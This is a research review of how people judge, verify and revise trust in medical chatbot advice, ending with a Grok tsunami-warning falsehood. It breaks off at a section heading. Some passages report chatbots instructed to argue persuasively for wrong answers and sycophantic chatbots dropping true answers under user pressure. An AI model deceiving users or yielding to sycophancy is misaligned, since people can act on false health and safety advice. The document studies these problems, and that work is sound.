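People who ask a chatbot for medical advice can be harmed by following a wrong answer or missing a right one. Researchers usually study the first problem by showing people written answers and asking what they would do. To study the second, researchers have to let people describe symptoms to a chatbot and then record what those people conclude.

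### Weak answers that read well

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could tell weak medical answers from good ones. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and based on their combined votes, 56% were classed as high accuracy and 44% as low. The researchers used 30 answers of each kind, plus 30 by HealthTap doctors, in three experiments with about 100 people each. Each participant read ten answers.

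In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Their accuracy was close to chance: they were right about 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones. They still rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5, whether they had guessed right or wrong.

In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They imagined that they were the patient and had asked their doctor the question.

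| Rating | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Answer is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants accepted nearly as many weak AI answers as good ones, which gives a discernment score (*T* − *F*) of only 0.08. They also rated the good AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. The differences in the last three rows were not significant, so there is no clear sign that people were less willing to follow a weak answer.

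MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* warns of "a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice". That goes further than the data, because the four doctors rated accuracy, not harm, and an answer counted as low accuracy even if three of them voted "maybe" and the fourth voted "yes". The paper also counts seeking unnecessary medical attention after a weak answer as a harm, but a patient who takes a bad answer to a doctor at least has a chance of hearing that it is wrong.

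Six other doctors rated the AI and HealthTap answers without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants who did not prefer the doctors' answers were therefore judging much as these six doctors did. Three of the original four doctors, who did know the source, rated the AI answers as much less accurate. Some AI answers may have ended up in the low-accuracy group partly because of that knowledge.

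The AI answers may have done well because people found them easier to understand. Participants rated their understanding at about 4.5 out of 5 for the AI answers and 3.97 for the doctors' answers, although the two were similar in length. HealthTap doctors seem to type quickly, and some of their answers contain spelling mistakes and unfinished thoughts.

In the third experiment, 100 people saw answers labelled as written by a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who wrote them. The labels had little effect, much as in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues. The one clear exception for AI answers was that people trusted the high-accuracy ones more when they were labelled as a doctor's, but this label did not significantly raise trust in the low-accuracy ones.

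GPT-3 is very old, but *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with later versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Five physicians saw clear differences in quality between the three chatbots' answers to patients' questions, but ten laypeople rated all three about equally. The laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, though they trusted Gemini's more accurate answers more. The study is too small to be conclusive, with only ten laypeople, whose average age was about 25.

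### Wrong advice that people notice

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found people much more discerning. In August 2025, 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot. The exchanges covered chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. For each complaint, an AI tool wrote two exchanges with correct advice and one with wrong advice.

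Wrong advice lowered trust by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. The paper does not list a question directly about trust, so this score presumably comes from one of the four things participants rated: whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion. Average willingness to follow the advice fell by a similar amount, from 5.1 for correct answers to 3.1 for wrong ones.

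Between 62% and 87% of participants judged each correct answer accurate. The wrong answers did worse, but all of them convinced some people:

| Wrong advice about | Intended tone | Judged it accurate | Judged it inaccurate | Would follow it (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 36% | 42% | 3.71 |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 27% | 42% | 3.75 |
| Rash | Confident | 22% | 58% | 2.87 |
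| Child with high fever | Confident | 17% | 71% | 2.54 |
| Heartburn | Confident | 11% | 77% | 2.44 |

People rejected the heartburn advice most often and the chest pain advice no more often than any other. This doesn't fit well with Denecke and Gabarron's suggestion that people spot false reassurance more easily when a complaint is widely known to be dangerous, like chest pain, than when it is ambiguous, like heartburn. The wording of the answers may explain more of the difference. The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because "Heartburn is never dangerous", and many people distrust a "never" in medicine. The headache answer, "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", is what a sensible friend might say, but it is bad advice because a headache with disturbed vision can be a sign of something serious.

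Tone seemed to matter little. Participants rated the chatbot as fairly confident whether its answer was meant to sound confident or tentative. But these ratings depended heavily on whether the advice was right. Every correct answer scored at least 4.82 out of 7 for confidence, and no wrong answer scored above 4.27. Participants may have rated answers as more confident when they believed them. Denecke and Gabarron did not check that the two tones differed, so their result is weak evidence against an effect of tone. Steyvers and colleagues, who varied the wording more carefully, found that hedging lowered people's confidence in an answer.

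People who felt more confident about understanding health information trusted the chatbot no more or less than others did. Health knowledge may still help people judge a chatbot's answers, because the analysis averaged trust across right and wrong answers. A knowledgeable person should trust the right ones more and the wrong ones less, and those two effects could cancel out in the average.

The survey has more basic limits. The researchers decided which answers were accurate without asking a clinician to check. They did not randomise the order of the exchanges or vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently. The 115 participants judged only five wrong answers. The statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between answers, so its narrow confidence interval (1.88 to 2.14 points) is a poor guide to how people would respond to five other pieces of bad advice.

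### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The contrast is large once the results are made comparable. The figures for Denecke and Gabarron are averages across their ten correct and five wrong answers.

| Study | Better answers accepted | Worse answers accepted | *T* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | 95% | 87% | 0.08 |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 75% | 23% | 0.53 |

Part of the gap comes from the response options, since Denecke and Gabarron let people choose "neutral" and Shekar and colleagues did not. But even if everyone who chose "neutral" had accepted the answer, the second score would still be 0.44.

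The main reason is probably that the bad answers were bad in different ways. Many of the low-accuracy answers in Shekar's study may have been vague or incomplete. One HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 answered that it might, but that this was "not guaranteed". The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. Nothing in GPT-3's answer would alert a reader who didn't already know this. The wrong answers in Denecke and Gabarron's study included telling someone to ignore a worsening symptom, which a reader could question without medical training.

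The questions also differed in how much prior knowledge people could draw on. Most adults have had heartburn or looked after someone with a fever, but few know anything about nerve pain at the back of the skull or how cannabis interacts with blood pressure drugs, both of which came up on HealthTap. This matches what epistemic vigilance predicts and fits the results of the laptop experiment by Lit and colleagues.

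The survey's design may also have helped Denecke and Gabarron's participants spot the wrong answers. The exchanges came in a fixed order, and if their numbering reflects that order, each wrong answer directly followed a correct one about the same complaint. Participants would have read that chest pain could be a heart attack and needed emergency care, then read an answer on the next page that played it down. Someone who asks a chatbot at home gets one answer and has nothing to compare it with. The survey may therefore overstate how well people would recognise wrong advice in practice.

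Finally, Denecke and Gabarron's participants knew that a chatbot was advising them, while those in the experiment that produced Shekar's 87% imagined that they had asked their own doctor. This gave them a reason to accept what they read.

Neither study shows that anyone followed bad advice, because both asked people what they would do about someone else's symptoms. This is a general weakness of the field. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found that studies of chatbots and self-diagnosis mostly measured people's intentions and rarely measured whether they followed the advice or sought care.

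*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment that comes closer to real life. The researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot and used medical records as well as surveys. Patients with the chatbot were less satisfied with their care and said they were less likely to follow medical advice. This was again only what people said they would do, but here the advice they might not follow was the doctor's. A chatbot might do harm by making people doubt good advice from elsewhere, even if it tells them nothing false.

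### When people miss the right answer

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) let people hold real conversations with a chatbot about fictional symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The researchers gave each of 1,298 people in the UK one or two scenarios and asked what the patient should do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions might explain the symptoms. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

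| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User reports one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People who used a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. A little under half of the control group named one. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. Around 43% of participants chose the right course of action, and those who were wrong tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

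Some of the loss happened before the chatbot replied. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the user's first message left out important details. Seven of these users supplied more later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, and so got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

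Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, at least half of the users failed to report it. This does not show that people simply ignored good advice, because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of these were correct. Users' final lists were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Shekar's participants had much the same problem telling good answers from weak ones.

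Users would have scored higher if they had trusted the chatbot more. A response counted as successful if it included at least one relevant condition, so copying down everything the chatbot suggested would have succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, about twice as often as users actually did. But they would also have written down many wrong conditions. A real patient has to decide what to do, and the models were much less reliable at that. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average.

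Participants' reasons for believing or doubting the chatbot varied. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms and later used them to test the chatbot's suggestions. This was a clever check, but withholding symptoms may have made the first suggestions worse.

### Would newer chatbots do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. Current models have more medical knowledge, but the tested models could already name a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Much of the failure came from the conversation, so a newer model would help mainly if its questions were better and its main advice were harder to miss.

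There is good evidence that chatbots diagnose more accurately when they ask questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final diagnosis. Among users who also reported a clinician's diagnosis, those four were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one. Some of the four worked through the questions doctors learn to ask and others made up their own, and there was no significant difference between the two approaches.

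Breda and colleagues counted the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses as correct if the right one was among the top five. They did not score what users concluded from the list, so the study does not show whether users would now avoid the second failure that Bean and colleagues found. Someone with five possible explanations for their symptoms still has to decide which to take seriously, and Bean's participants struggled to choose from two or three.

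Newer models still make mistakes about urgency. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on triage (deciding how soon a patient needs care). They scored 63.6% on average when they had to pick one of four letters without asking questions, and 70.1% when they could answer more naturally. Some of the errors attributed to chatbots may therefore come from the test. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency and made major safety errors. Users who learned to follow a chatbot more readily would also follow its wrong advice.

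### Vaccine myths among people who use AI for health

If people absorb wrong medical advice from chatbots in everyday life, those who use them most might hold more false beliefs. A May 2026 KFF poll found some evidence of this pattern. Among adults who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% said it was definitely or probably true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Among those who never used AI for health, the figure was 20%. Weekly users were also more likely to accept myths about mRNA vaccines, which include some Covid-19 vaccines.

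Most of these people were unsure. Fewer than one in ten of all adults polled called any of the four myths definitely true, and at least half answered "probably true" or "probably false" to each. The link with AI use remained after KFF adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, education and political party.

The poll still doesn't show that chatbots caused the beliefs, because KFF asked about AI use and vaccines at the same time. People may have believed the myth before they used a chatbot. Two-thirds of adults had already heard it, and it goes back to a retracted study from the 1990s. People who doubt vaccines may also turn to chatbots because they don't trust doctors. In the same poll, 46% of adults without a health care provider they trusted believed that Covid-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of those with one. KFF doesn't list having a trusted provider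 among its controls for the link with AI.

Social media could also explain some of the link. People who used social media for health weekly were even more likely to believe the autism myth (37%, against 16% of those who never did), and many of them may also use AI. Chatbots seem an unlikely source of this myth, since vaccines were one of the two topics on which they did best in the audit by Tiller and colleagues. They could still reinforce it if they agree with users who already believe it.

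Belief in the autism myth has barely changed over the past few years, even though many more people now use AI for health, but this is only weak evidence that using AI doesn't increase belief. The share of adults using AI for health at least monthly rose by 12 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. Even if using it caused the whole 15-point gap, belief among all adults would have risen by only about 1.8 points (0.12 × 15), which is within the poll's margin of error of 3 points either way.

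### Do patients check the answers?

Believing a wrong answer does less harm if the person checks it before acting. Denecke and Gabarron's participants often said they would. Of those who read the wrong advice about headaches, 36% thought it was accurate, but 74% of all participants would have sought a second opinion. The share was about 88% for the wrong advice on chest pain, a rash and heartburn, but only 41% for the wrong advice about a child's fever. These figures are again for intentions, and checking tends to look more common when people are asked what they would do than when their behaviour is recorded. In the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, which logged what people did, nearly a third of participants checked nothing.

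Surveys of real patients give limited evidence, partly because they seldom cover whether people checked a particular answer. In KFF's poll from early 2026, 32% of adults had used AI for health information in the past year, while 80% had asked a doctor and 68% had used a search engine. Most people who use AI for health information therefore probably use other sources too, but perhaps for different problems. A search is also not always an independent check, because search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the results.

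In *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, Alzghaibi (2026) surveyed 475 adults with diabetes or high blood pressure, recruited through online support groups and mostly using their phones in Arabic. Of these, 54.8% agreed that they use a chatbot to verify health information from social media or elsewhere online, and 46% agreed that it helps them tell reliable information from misinformation. About 45% said they trusted the medical information it gives, while 67% were comfortable relying on it alongside professional care.

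Members of online support groups are probably more used to digital tools than most patients, so these percentages may not apply widely. But checking with a chatbot makes sense for someone who sees a dubious remedy in a WhatsApp group, since the chatbot will often be more accurate than the person who posted it. The risk is that patients treat the chatbot's answer as final. If it is wrong, only their doctor is likely to catch the mistake, and the doctor can do so only if they mention it.

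## What happens when a chatbot's answer is contradicted?

A chatbot's answer can conflict with what the user already believes, with another source such as a doctor, or with the chatbot's own later answer. Users who disagree with the answer from the start have a reason to question it, but those who learn only later that it was wrong may already have drawn other conclusions from it.

### When the user believes something else

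An early experiment suggested that people change their minds about health claims quite easily. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (*Right, No Matter Why*, 2023) asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). An AI fact-checker then gave its verdict on each statement, and participants could change their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, some also saw a poor explanation (one mentioned cats when the statement was about humans), and some also saw a plausible one written by ChatGPT.

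Depending on the statement and the explanation, 41% to 89% of participants moved towards the verdict, and 10% to 57% changed sides or took a side for the first time. Poor explanations were about as persuasive as no explanation. Five of the statements came with wrong verdicts, and on three of these, most participants had been right before they saw the verdict. Plausible explanations turned the majority against the truth on all three, poor explanations did so on one, and verdicts without an explanation on none.

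These figures include people who already agreed with the AI and only became more certain, so they don't measure how often people change their minds when an AI contradicts them. People's trust in the fact-checker also only weakly predicted how far their views moved. Across the ten statements, the correlation averaged about .30 when the fact-checker gave only a verdict and .16 when it gave a plausible explanation. As in Danry's experiment with news headlines, people seem to have judged a good explanation partly on its merits.

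In a newer experiment by Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (*What's the Difference?*, 2026), 81 people, mostly under 35, read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence, heard an AI voice recommend a diagnosis, and chose again. The researchers had scripted the voice to agree with four of each person's choices and contradict the other four.

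Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, but contradiction lowered it by only 0.09. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's existing beliefs.

However, an unbiased person could show the same pattern. Suppose a woman thinks her chosen diagnosis is 50% likely to be right and the other two are 25% likely each. She also thinks the AI names the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If the AI agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 82%. If it names one of the other diagnoses, she should switch to that one and be 61% confident in it, compared with 50% in her original choice. Participants who switched were slightly more confident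 in their new diagnosis than in their old one (by 0.24 points), while those who kept their diagnosis became less confident (by 0.36). These opposite changes largely cancelled out in the average.

Participants abandoned nearly half of their diagnoses after hearing two or three sentences. The researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so the experiment cannot show how many of these changes were mistakes. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no significant difference, although participants rated the human-sounding one as more trustworthy.

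Few of these participants were sure of their first choice, and people might be less likely to change their answer when they are sure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in one of four experiments. Students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. A chatbot built on GPT-4.5 later argued against the correct answer that each student was most confident about. The students had been 95% confident on average, but 42% of those who discussed the question with the chatbot changed to the wrong answer, compared with 17% when the chatbot displayed a wrong answer without giving reasons.

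People were still less likely to abandon a correct answer if they had been more confident in it. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI would talk someone out of a correct answer 82% of the time if they had been 50% confident in it, and 60% of the time if they had been 90% confident.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants kept exactly the same belief in 22.1% of cases, whatever the AI's position. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), some participants became more committed to their view when a chatbot discussed a policy in terms of values they did not share. The chatbot used only factual information, so they were probably resisting the values rather than the facts.

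### When an AI and a doctor disagree

A user who hears conflicting advice from a doctor and an AI may lose trust in either. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied trust in the doctor. In an online session about stress, 135 American adults talked to "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed (Penn State, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*).

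When CareBot disagreed with the doctor, participants saw more medical uncertainty, which was associated with lower trust in the doctor. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor lazier. Penn State's article links the perceived laziness to disagreement, but the paper's abstract is the more reliable source for the findings. Disagreement created the most uncertainty among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans, as the machine heuristic would predict.

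Some loss of trust is reasonable, because two advisers who contradict each other cannot both be right. The experiment doesn't show whether people lose trust in the adviser who is wrong. It also involved no real doctor. According to Penn State, the effects appeared only when participants found Dr. Alex human-like.

People do not always side with an AI that contradicts a doctor. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine getting the results of a lung cancer scan. When a radiologist alone advised waiting six months for another scan, 63% chose to wait. When the radiologist advised waiting but an AI recommended immediate further tests, 47.9% chose to wait, and participants rated the radiologist lower. When the radiologist recommended immediate tests and the AI advised waiting, 64.5% followed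 the radiologist, and the radiologist's ratings did not fall.

Participants thus tended to favour whichever adviser was more cautious. If patients do the same, an AI's false alarm could undermine a doctor's good advice more easily than false reassurance could.

Accounts from real patients and doctors differ on which source patients doubt when a chatbot and a doctor disagree. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* reports that patients checked chatbots' answers against their doctors' explanations and trusted the chatbots less when the two conflicted. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, some Korean psychiatrists said that patients checked their doctors' advice against a chatbot and sometimes became less willing to follow treatment. Perhaps patients doubt whichever source they already trusted less, and people newly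 diagnosed with cancer have strong reasons to rely on their doctors.

Agreement between a doctor and a chatbot can also overcome a patient's own belief. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes a patient with stomach pain who suspected a virus. The chatbot and the doctor both attributed the pain to the patient's recent diet. Their agreement made the patient more willing to accept the diagnosis and more trusting of the doctor.

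*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that second opinions made people less likely to follow an AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. A second opinion therefore does not necessarily make people better at telling good advice from bad.

### When a chatbot corrects its own mistake

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot's error. They recruited 120 people to spend about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite dish and said it liked Italian food. During a conversation about health, Drew presented a myth as fact. The myths were that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed.

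Participants rated how strongly they believed the myth and chatted with Drew a little longer. Each then received a correction from one of three randomly assigned sources: Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page.

| Average result | Drew corrects itself | Dr. Kerry corrects Drew | Web page corrects Drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief in the myth (seven-point scale) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.61 |
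| Drew is trustworthy (1–7) | 5.59 | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Drew is an expert (1–7) | 5.52 | 4.72 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief by about the same amount (*p* = .638), though with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point. Participants did not rate the myths before Drew brought them up. Both are common misconceptions, so some people probably believed them already.

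Drew seemed more trustworthy and more expert after correcting itself. Sen and Lee infer that only self-correction avoided damaging the chatbot's credibility, but no group talked to a Drew that made no mistake, and nobody rated its trustworthiness before the correction. Drew's score of 5.59 could therefore be lower, or even higher, than it would have been without the error. Sen and Lee acknowledge that trust did not fully recover for some participants in the self-correction group.

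The reported tests also imply that Sen and Lee analysed about 102 of the 120 people. If the people left out had reacted differently, the groups might no longer be fully comparable. When Drew corrected itself, participants saw it give an additional accurate, well-argued answer just before they rated it. That answer could have raised its expertise score even if admitting the error had no effect.

Participants' comments suggest that admitting the error did matter. One person in the self-correction group wrote that Drew's willingness to check its statements "makes him appear more honest". Someone in the expert group, who had used the same friendly chatbot, decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

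This difference is central to research on *trust repair*, or how to restore trust after a failure. Sen and Lee draw on a theory that separates failures of competence from failures of integrity, much as Mayer separates ability from integrity. After a failure of competence, the best way to repair trust is to show that one can find and fix the problem. Correcting one false statement reassures users less if they suspect it was a lie.

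Users are poor at telling whether a chatbot has made a mistake or was instructed to mislead them. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, the researchers instructed a chatbot to argue for wrong answers. It gave some participants wrong advice on four questions in a row, and they learned the right answer each time. They thought it about equally likely that the chatbot had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). A chatbot that corrects itself could make a planted falsehood look like an honest mistake, as Drew's did to some participants.

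Sen and Lee also found that when Drew corrected itself, people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more (*r* = .38). There was almost no such link when the correction came from Dr. Kerry (*r* = −.12) or the web page (*r* = −.02). Liking for Drew also predicted belief change, but only when Drew corrected itself.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on trust. The correlation of .38 is only just significantly different from the one in the expert group (*p* = .045), and the same test gives about *p* = .09 for the web page group. Sen and Lee report an overall test showing that the effect of self-disclosure differed significantly between the groups, but they report no such test for liking. Participants also rated the relationship after the correction, so a convincing correction may have made them feel closer to Drew.

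An apology seems to matter less than a correction, at least after a chatbot has made something up. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbots' errors followed by different apologies. People generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but they had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented something. An apology that people prefer may still not restore their trust.

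Outside experiments, many people say that false answers have not changed their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said chatbots' made-up answers had not affected their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Some of the 49% may have already expected errors.

### When a chatbot backs down

Chatbots sometimes change their answer during an argument. Jones and colleagues instructed their chatbots to defend an assigned answer, but the chatbots abandoned it in 8% of the conversations in which it was false and in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. When a chatbot abandoned its answer, 8% of the people who had disagreed with it adopted that answer, compared with 71% when the chatbot kept defending it.

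Some of that gap may arise because users with strong arguments are both more likely to make a chatbot give in and less likely to be persuaded. Users also cannot rely on a chatbot to give in. In a later version of the experiment, GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions on which chatbots gave in most often.

A chatbot can change its answer without correcting a mistake. A sycophantic chatbot may abandon a true answer because the user objects, and in breaking news the facts may have changed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people can become less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation is visibly inconsistent.

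### Why corrected claims still influence people

People often keep relying on a claim after learning it was false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the usual experiment. People read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and later read that this was false. They then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Corrections usually make people rely on the false claim less, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it.

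*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes two main explanations for why people keep relying on a false claim after it has been corrected. One is that they remember both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. The other is that they build a mental picture of what happened and never fully revise it. For example, if people were told that flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, removing the liquids from the picture leaves the fire unexplained, so they may keep the false cause.

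Hey and colleagues tested these explanations with 435 people, who read that a waterworks had closed because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and then read a retraction. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. The original claim had more lasting influence when it came from a journalist, and less when a journalist retracted it. The source made a difference only if participants knew who it was before they read the statement, which favours the idea that people fail to revise their mental picture.

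If the same is true of chatbots, learning that a chatbot is unreliable will do little to weaken a user's belief in claims they have already absorbed. When a chatbot corrects itself, its credibility would also strengthen both the original falsehood and the correction. In earlier experiments, Hey and colleagues found that the credibility of the original source and that of the correcting source had effects of similar size, so the two might roughly cancel out when both are the same chatbot.

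Sen and Lee measured belief just after the correction, so they could not tell whether the myths continued to influence people. For example, a woman with low iron might accept that spinach is not an exceptional source and rate the myth as false, but still buy spinach a week later instead of asking her doctor about supplements.

Discrediting the source of a false claim can make a correction more effective. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, had 292 people read invented news reports, including one in which a researcher promoted a drug for menopause symptoms. Pointing out that the drug's maker had funded the researcher made people rely on the claim less. Correcting the claim reduced their reliance more, and doing both reduced it most.

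A chatbot that corrects itself may therefore make the correction less effective by protecting its own credibility. But the conflicts of interest in Ecker and colleagues' first experiment suggest dishonesty, and an ordinary error may not discredit a chatbot in the same way. Sen and Lee found no sign that corrections worked better when they left Drew less credible.

### Whether people believe the next wrong answer

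If people still trust a chatbot after one error, they can find its next error more convincing. Sen and Lee studied only one error, but Jones and colleagues studied what happens after several. In three of their experiments, some participants discussed four questions with a chatbot that was always right, and others with one that was always wrong. The chatbot then argued against their answer to a fifth question. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

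| Participant's view on the fifth question | Feedback | Adopted the chatbot's answer after it had been right four times | After it had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers did not make people significantly less likely to follow the chatbot on the fifth question, even though they noticed some of the errors. Among the unsure participants who got no feedback, those with the always-wrong chatbot thought it had been wrong more often than those with the always-right one did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

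A self-correction is a kind of feedback, because it tells the user that an earlier answer was wrong. But it may also suggest that the chatbot catches its mistakes. One of Sen and Lee's participants wrote, "Knowing he can correct misinformation makes me more confident in Drew". Whether that confidence makes sense depends on how many errors the chatbot misses. If a share *e* of its answers are wrong and it corrects a share *c* of those, then the share of answers that are wrong and stay uncorrected is

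*e* × (1 − *c*)

If a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong and corrects nine-tenths of those errors, 1% of its answers remain false. If it corrects only a tenth of them, 9% remain false. A user who sees a single correction cannot tell from it how often the chatbot corrects its errors.

Yazan and colleagues' quiz gives a rough idea of how much the extra trust could affect people's acceptance of false answers. Correcting itself gave Drew an advantage of about 0.6 standard deviations of trust. In the quiz, one standard deviation more trust was associated with twice the odds of accepting a false answer, so 0.6 would raise a typical participant's acceptance rate from about 35% to 45%. The two studies used different trust questionnaires, and the link in the quiz may not be wholly causal, so the real effect on whether people accept a chatbot's next error could be much smaller.

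## Does trust in chatbots work differently in a crisis?

A correction helps only if it arrives before people act on the mistake. In July 2025, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast, authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2.43 pm. That evening Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the authorities had cancelled the warning at 3.23 pm and that "Hawaii is safe". The warning stayed in force until after 10.30 pm. Four minutes after its false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). Someone who read only the first answer would not have known that Grok had contradicted it. The tsunami did no major damage.

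False answers are harder to catch in an emergency. Few facts are available in the first hours, and a correct answer may be out of date two hours later. People can't compare a claim with what they already know if the event has only just begun, so they lose one of the two checks in Sperber's account of epistemic vigilance. Other sources may have no information yet, or may be repeating rumours, which spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026). People under stress also take in complex information less well, as *When chatbots talk about risks* (Geiger, Reining and Wachenfeld-Schell, 2026) notes in a review of research on crisis communication.

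Corrections tend to come late. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) reports that engagement with viral posts can have a half-life of under two hours. If engagement halves every two hours, 87.5% of it has already happened by the time a correction appears six hours later.

People who cannot check a chatbot's answer or consult other sources have little besides their trust in the chatbot to help them decide whether to believe it. In theory, trust should therefore matter more in a crisis than in a quiz, but the evidence for this is indirect.

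### Grok and the Bondi Beach shooting

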